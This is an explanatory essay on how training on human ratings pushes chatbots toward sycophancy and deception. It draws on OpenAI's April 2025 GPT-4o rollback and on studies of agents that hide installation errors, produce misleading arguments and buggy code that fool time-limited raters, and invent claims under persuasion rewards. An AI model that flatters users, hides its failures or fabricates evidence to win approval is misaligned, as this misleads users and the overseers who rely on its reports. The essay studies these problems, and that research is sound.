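About half a year later, OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

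OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail about the training. OpenAI scores each reply on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weights on these signals shape the final model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

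In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The thumbs-up signal was one of several suspected causes, and neither of OpenAI's explanations describes an experiment that removed only that signal.

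Changes that are harmless separately can together lead a chatbot to flatter its users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on an added signal that favours agreement, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the main signal has a weight of 0.75 and the added signal 0.25, the honest reply wins by 0.725 to 0.65. If a second change with the same bias raises the total added weight to 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. A developer who tests each change alone will not see the flattering reply win.

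*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* includes comments from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who said this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs data. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doesn't believe anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI may have used thumbs data earlier in some other form, since in its first explanation it had described learning from thumbs clicks as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

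### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model and the rest kept the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests rely on thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs clicks. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test too, so the test couldn't reveal that the model was too eager to please.

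A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off about the model. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the good metrics more weight than these vague doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also planned to change the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy, and to give users more control over its personality.

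OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when it uses feedback, but it did not commit in either explanation to dropping thumbs clicks as a reward. This change should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But a system that optimises for satisfaction over months can also gain more reward by changing what satisfies its users, as the theory of changing preferences predicts.

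The case supports the simulation by showing that real users do sometimes reward agreeable replies over better ones, and that a company can miss the result even with several kinds of test. But it does not show a model singling out vulnerable users. OpenAI's update made the model more agreeable to users in general, which is partly why the company noticed within days. A model that behaved badly with one person in fifty would have left far less evidence in the same data. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a weakness shared by only 0.1% of them would have affected half a million people.

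### Sycophancy in 2026

More recently, Anthropic measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the results on his blog in May 2026. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

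These figures come from real conversations, so unlike the quiz questions in standard tests, they can capture behaviour that depends on what a user has revealed. But they don't show whether training on ratings caused the sycophancy. An automatic classifier may also miss subtle steering, as the veto model did with the film festival. Anthropic divided the results by topic, so they don't show whether the sycophantic replies went mainly to the people most likely to act on them.

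## Raters who cannot see, or do not notice, what they are rating

Thumbs-up clicks from users are usually an extra source of feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a chatbot on human judgements, developers recruit raters to compare replies. Unlike users, these raters have instructions and no personal reason to want a particular answer. But they may see only part of what happened, and their judgements may be less settled than a click suggests.

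### Turning comparisons into scores

RLHF has three steps:

1. Raters see a prompt with two replies and pick the better one.
2. The developers train a reward model to give every reply a score r, so that differences in score predict the raters' choices.
3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

The usual formula for the second step, the Bradley-Terry model, is

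P(rater picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

If raters pick reply a over reply b half the time, the two replies get equal scores. If they pick a 73% of the time, its score is 1 point higher, and if they pick it 88% of the time, 2 points higher. During training, the reward model's loss on each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen reply 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scored it 2 points lower.

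This is the same noisily rational person as in the assistance games. If raters see everything and choose exactly as the formula assumes, enough comparisons determine every score up to an added constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what the reward model learns when raters don't see everything.

### An installation log

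In their setting, s is what actually happened, G(s) is its true value to the rater, and o(s) is the part the rater sees, such as a log file. The rater considers everything that might have produced this log, gives each possibility s′ a probability B(s′ | o), and judges the log by its average value. The reward model therefore learns

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over s′,

and the best policy under this reward is the one whose logs look best.

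Suppose an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 to the user, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The attempt is equally likely to succeed, which adds 10, or fail, which subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a command that discards error messages. If the installation fails with the errors hidden, that subtracts another 1, and the log shows only the driver, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

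A rater who sees this short log thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped (a total of 1) or hidden a failure (a total of −5), so they value the log at −2. They value an openly reported failure at −4.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | Average value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 1 | −2 |
| It installs CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
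| It installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The trained agent hides its errors. This rater already suspects a hidden failure half the time, but would have to suspect it more than five times in six before the agent did better by being honest.

Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases where, compared with an optimal policy, the agent's policy looks better to the rater and the rater overestimates its value by more on average. They use *overjustification* for cases where the agent reduces the rater's underestimates in a way that lowers the true value. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting telling an adviser about last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

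Their example of overjustification is an agent installing NumPy, a mathematics package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can add an option that prints a long log, which the user dislikes. If a quiet success is worth 5, a success with the log 4 and a failure −1, and success and failure are equally likely, then a quiet installation is truly worth 2 on average and one with the log 1.5. But a rater who gives only a 10% chance that silence means success values a quiet success at 0.5 and the quiet installation at −0.25, so the agent prints the log.

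A more trusting rater doesn't help. If they think silence means success 90% of the time, they value a silent log at 4.5, and the agent can get all of this credit without installing NumPy. With these numbers, the agent prints the long log if the rater's trust is below 30% and skips the installation if it is above, so no level of trust makes it install the package quietly.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two faults must appear whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to a truly best one, provided the same events always produce the same log. Write J for a policy's true average value, J_obs for its value in the rater's eyes, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the average over- and underestimate. Then

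J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

If a policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, the left side has increased. So either E⁺ has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ has fallen, which is overjustification. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Correcting for what the rater believes

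If the developers know what raters believe when they see each log, they can try to work backwards to the true values. This works in the NumPy example. Let v be the value of stopping once Python, which NumPy needs, is installed. The rater can't tell stopping from a quiet success, but can identify three other sequences of events from their logs: doing nothing (0), failing to install NumPy before Python is installed (−1), and failing afterwards (v − 1). Combining these values gives (v − 1) − (−1) + 0 = v. Once the developers know v and how likely the rater thinks a silent log is to mean success, they can calculate the value of a quiet success.

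The CUDA example can't be solved this way. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent had arranged to suppress errors. If the rater thinks these equally likely, we can learn from their choices only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. Both might be worth 10, or success with errors showing might be worth 0 and success with errors suppressed 20, in which case the agent should suppress them. The rater would make the same choices in both cases, however many comparisons they made.

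In general, two accounts of the true values lead to identical choices exactly when their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible log. Only differences that could arise from summing the rewards from each step count, and this restriction makes it possible to recover the true values from the rater's choices in the NumPy example.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated rater in four versions of these examples. The corrected method found the best policy in three, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the rater's choices hadn't determined which policy was best. They also construct a case in which a reward function that fits the choices perfectly leads to a worse policy than no correction.

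When the choices do determine the values, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, and real raters differ from one another, don't compute averages, and don't hold beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the theory of such belief models. Developers could instead show some raters the full record, or let raters question the agent about what it did, though an answer would help only if it came from something like the diamond vault's direct translator.

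### Raters with three minutes

Real raters also miss things in front of them because they run out of time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training leads models to exploit this. It distinguishes the true reward (whether an answer is correct), the human reward (whether a rater thinks it is correct) and the training reward (an automatic stand-in for the rater).

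One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argue for the choice. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on this task twice, with a different reward model each time. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' replies. The other task was to write programs. In a pilot study, raters mostly ran two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

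They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They had the passage, could run the programs, earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after |
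|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study that uses the experiment as an example, puts the change at −1.8 points for the general reward model. Guessing between two options gives an error rate of 50%. The raters did only a little better than that at the start, and they did worse than that with the task-specific reward model.

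The raters put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on answers in both cases and spent slightly longer on the later programs, but the outputs had become harder to fault. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic journals with invented statistics, which a rater cited as the reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs were more tangled, so raters gave up reading them and relied on their own tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the pre-RLHF model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

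As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the models learned to persuade because of the faulty reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing passage

The published account left out a fault in the reward. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the question task and found that neither reward model received the passage. Each scored only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. The language model did receive the passage, but the program cut it off so early that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training, the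 language model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the newer model but removed the passage, the reward rose while accuracy stayed close to guessing. They don't count this as reward hacking, because accuracy didn't fall. But it is roughly the pattern that worried Wen and colleagues. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with raters, so nobody has tested whether this version would fool people.

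*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text, and that many companies shorten inputs to save computing power. The first reason is hard to reconcile with their own study, because the human raters had the passage, so the reward model was given less information than the people it stood in for.

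The evidence still supports a narrower claim than the original: a language model trained on a judge that can't check its answers learned to fool people who could have checked them but had little time. This fits Lang and colleagues' theory well. It doesn't show that a carefully built system would do the same, and the replication suggests that a model that can get more reward by being right may learn to be right. The programming result seems more robust. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that systems trained on users' ratings have acted on it.

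*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes two Qwen3 models that were rewarded only for shifting a listener's belief, regardless of whether their claims were correct. With a stubborn listener, one model went from about one invented claim per game to more than six within 100 training steps. This is an extreme case, since hardly any developer would choose such a reward on purpose, but it shows how quickly a model can learn to make things up when the reward doesn't depend on the truth.

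### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

Raters who see everything and have enough time could still be a poor source if they don't have stable preferences to report. Psychologists have long suspected that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

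Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied a related test to the rating of chatbot replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public set of comparisons released by Anthropic. After some choices, a new page showed the reply they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, as if they had chosen it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged. In a classic version of the test with photographs of faces, 87% of swaps went unchallenged.

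The explanations for the swapped replies give a more mixed picture:

- 42 praised features of the reply on the screen, which the participant had turned down.
- 69 described the reply that the participant had originally picked.
- 71 were too vague to match with either.

People in the middle group evidently remembered something about their choice. Some may have noticed the swap and not bothered to say so. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a company that collects only clicks, but it matters for the claim that preferences are unstable.

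The swap also came after the participant had chosen, so an ordinary rating system would already have recorded the right answer. The study shows that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch errors in the record, but not that 91% of ratings, or any particular share, are unreliable. Measuring stability would require giving the same people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves to later work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but people can disagree with each other while each remains consistent.

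Wu is the only author of this preprint, and the sample is small. The stated margin of error, 86.2% to 94.2%, was calculated as if the 200 swaps were independent, but each person contributed four, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Language models sorted most of the explanations. Professional raters often keep both replies on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

Replacing people with language models would not clearly help either. Wu falsely told fifteen models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected, and nine of them almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu stated their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

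### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Errors also get into the record in other ways. Wu mentions that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings, went unnoticed for months after the ratings were released. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

Wu trained two small reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels. The average score gap between the preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other. Reward models are usually checked by their accuracy, which is how often they rank a pair of replies as the raters did. Wu reports accuracy in detail for the smaller model, where it fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of the labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

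The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose 80% of raters prefer reply a. If a share q of the labels is reversed at random, the recorded preference becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2q) × 0.3.

| Labels reversed | Recorded preference for a | Score gap that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 22% | 67% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap between the scores halves when about 22% of the labels are wrong, but reply a still ranks first until half of them are. With unlimited data, random errors would shrink the scores without changing which reply ranks first, so the steady accuracy would be reassuring. With limited data, chance can more easily reverse a smaller gap. Wu found that when 30% of the labels were reversed at random, the smaller model changed its ranking of about 20% of the test pairs. When the reversed 30% were the closest calls, it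 changed its ranking of 40% of the pairs, and the signal nearly vanished. Real mistakes probably cluster in close calls too, so random reversal may understate the harm.

Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and checked the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing from more replies helped less as more labels were wrong. With 50% of the labels wrong, the model's choices were no better than random picks, yet the scores it gave them kept rising with the number of replies.

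Both halves of that last result have simple explanations. Labels reversed at random half the time hold no information. The highest score also tends to rise with the number of scores, whatever they measure. One die averages 3.5, the higher of two dice averages about 4.5, and the highest of 64 is almost always a 6. The result is still a practical warning, because a developer who watched only the scores would see what looked like steady progress. The check was limited because the judge was another reward model, not a person. Wu also didn't train a language model on any of the corrupted rewards.

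### One round of rating and many

Wen and colleagues fixed the reward before they began to train the language model. The model still learned to persuade, even though it couldn't tire raters, pressure them or choose whom to ask. A finished reward model prevents the agent from influencing how evidence turns into scores, but the agent can still influence the evidence itself. For example, the agent that installs CUDA can produce a short log, even though it can't change what raters think of one.

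A single round of training can also turn a slight bias in the ratings into consistent behaviour. Suppose raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The flattering reply then scores 0.2 points more, and a language model that fully maximises the score will flatter every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which a bias in the comparisons biases the reward and then the trained model's behaviour.

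Developers often collect new comparisons from raters, partly because the reward model's scores become less reliable as the language model's replies move further from those the raters compared. The new comparisons involve the new model's replies, and the raters have by now seen what such models do. So the language model trained in one round affects what the next round's reward model learns.

Greater suspicion among raters can correct the agent's behaviour. Suppose the raters find out that the CUDA agent hides its errors, and afterwards think a short log means a hidden failure 90% of the time. They now value a short log at −4.4, less than an honest failure at −4, so the next agent shows its errors. But if months of honest logs bring their suspicion back down to 50%, the agent after that will hide errors again. Suspicion also fails when the installation works only one time in ten and the agent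 should stop. A rater with 90% suspicion values stopping lowest, at −4.4, and an open attempt at −2.5, so the agent openly attempts an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues show that if the chance of success is below one in three, no level of suspicion produces the right behaviour.

Within each round, an agent trained on a fixed reward gains nothing by making raters easier to please next time. But developers can select for this behavior if they compare several versions over many rounds and keep the one that ends up with the best ratings. A version that has made its raters more trusting will then tend to win, much as retraining could lead a video service to optimize over a longer period than any single recommendation does.

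Raters' tastes may shift as well as their expectations. Wu cites experiments in which people who had unknowingly defended a face they hadn't chosen carried the new preference into later choices, and others in which reversing people's answers to a political survey changed their voting intentions. It is unknown whether months of rating a chatbot's replies would have a similar effect, and Wu's study couldn't test this because each participant took part only once. Developers could look for such a shift by mixing old pairs into each new round and giving some pairs to people who have never rated before. They could also have a sample judged without a time limit, as was done to get the correct answers for the reading task.
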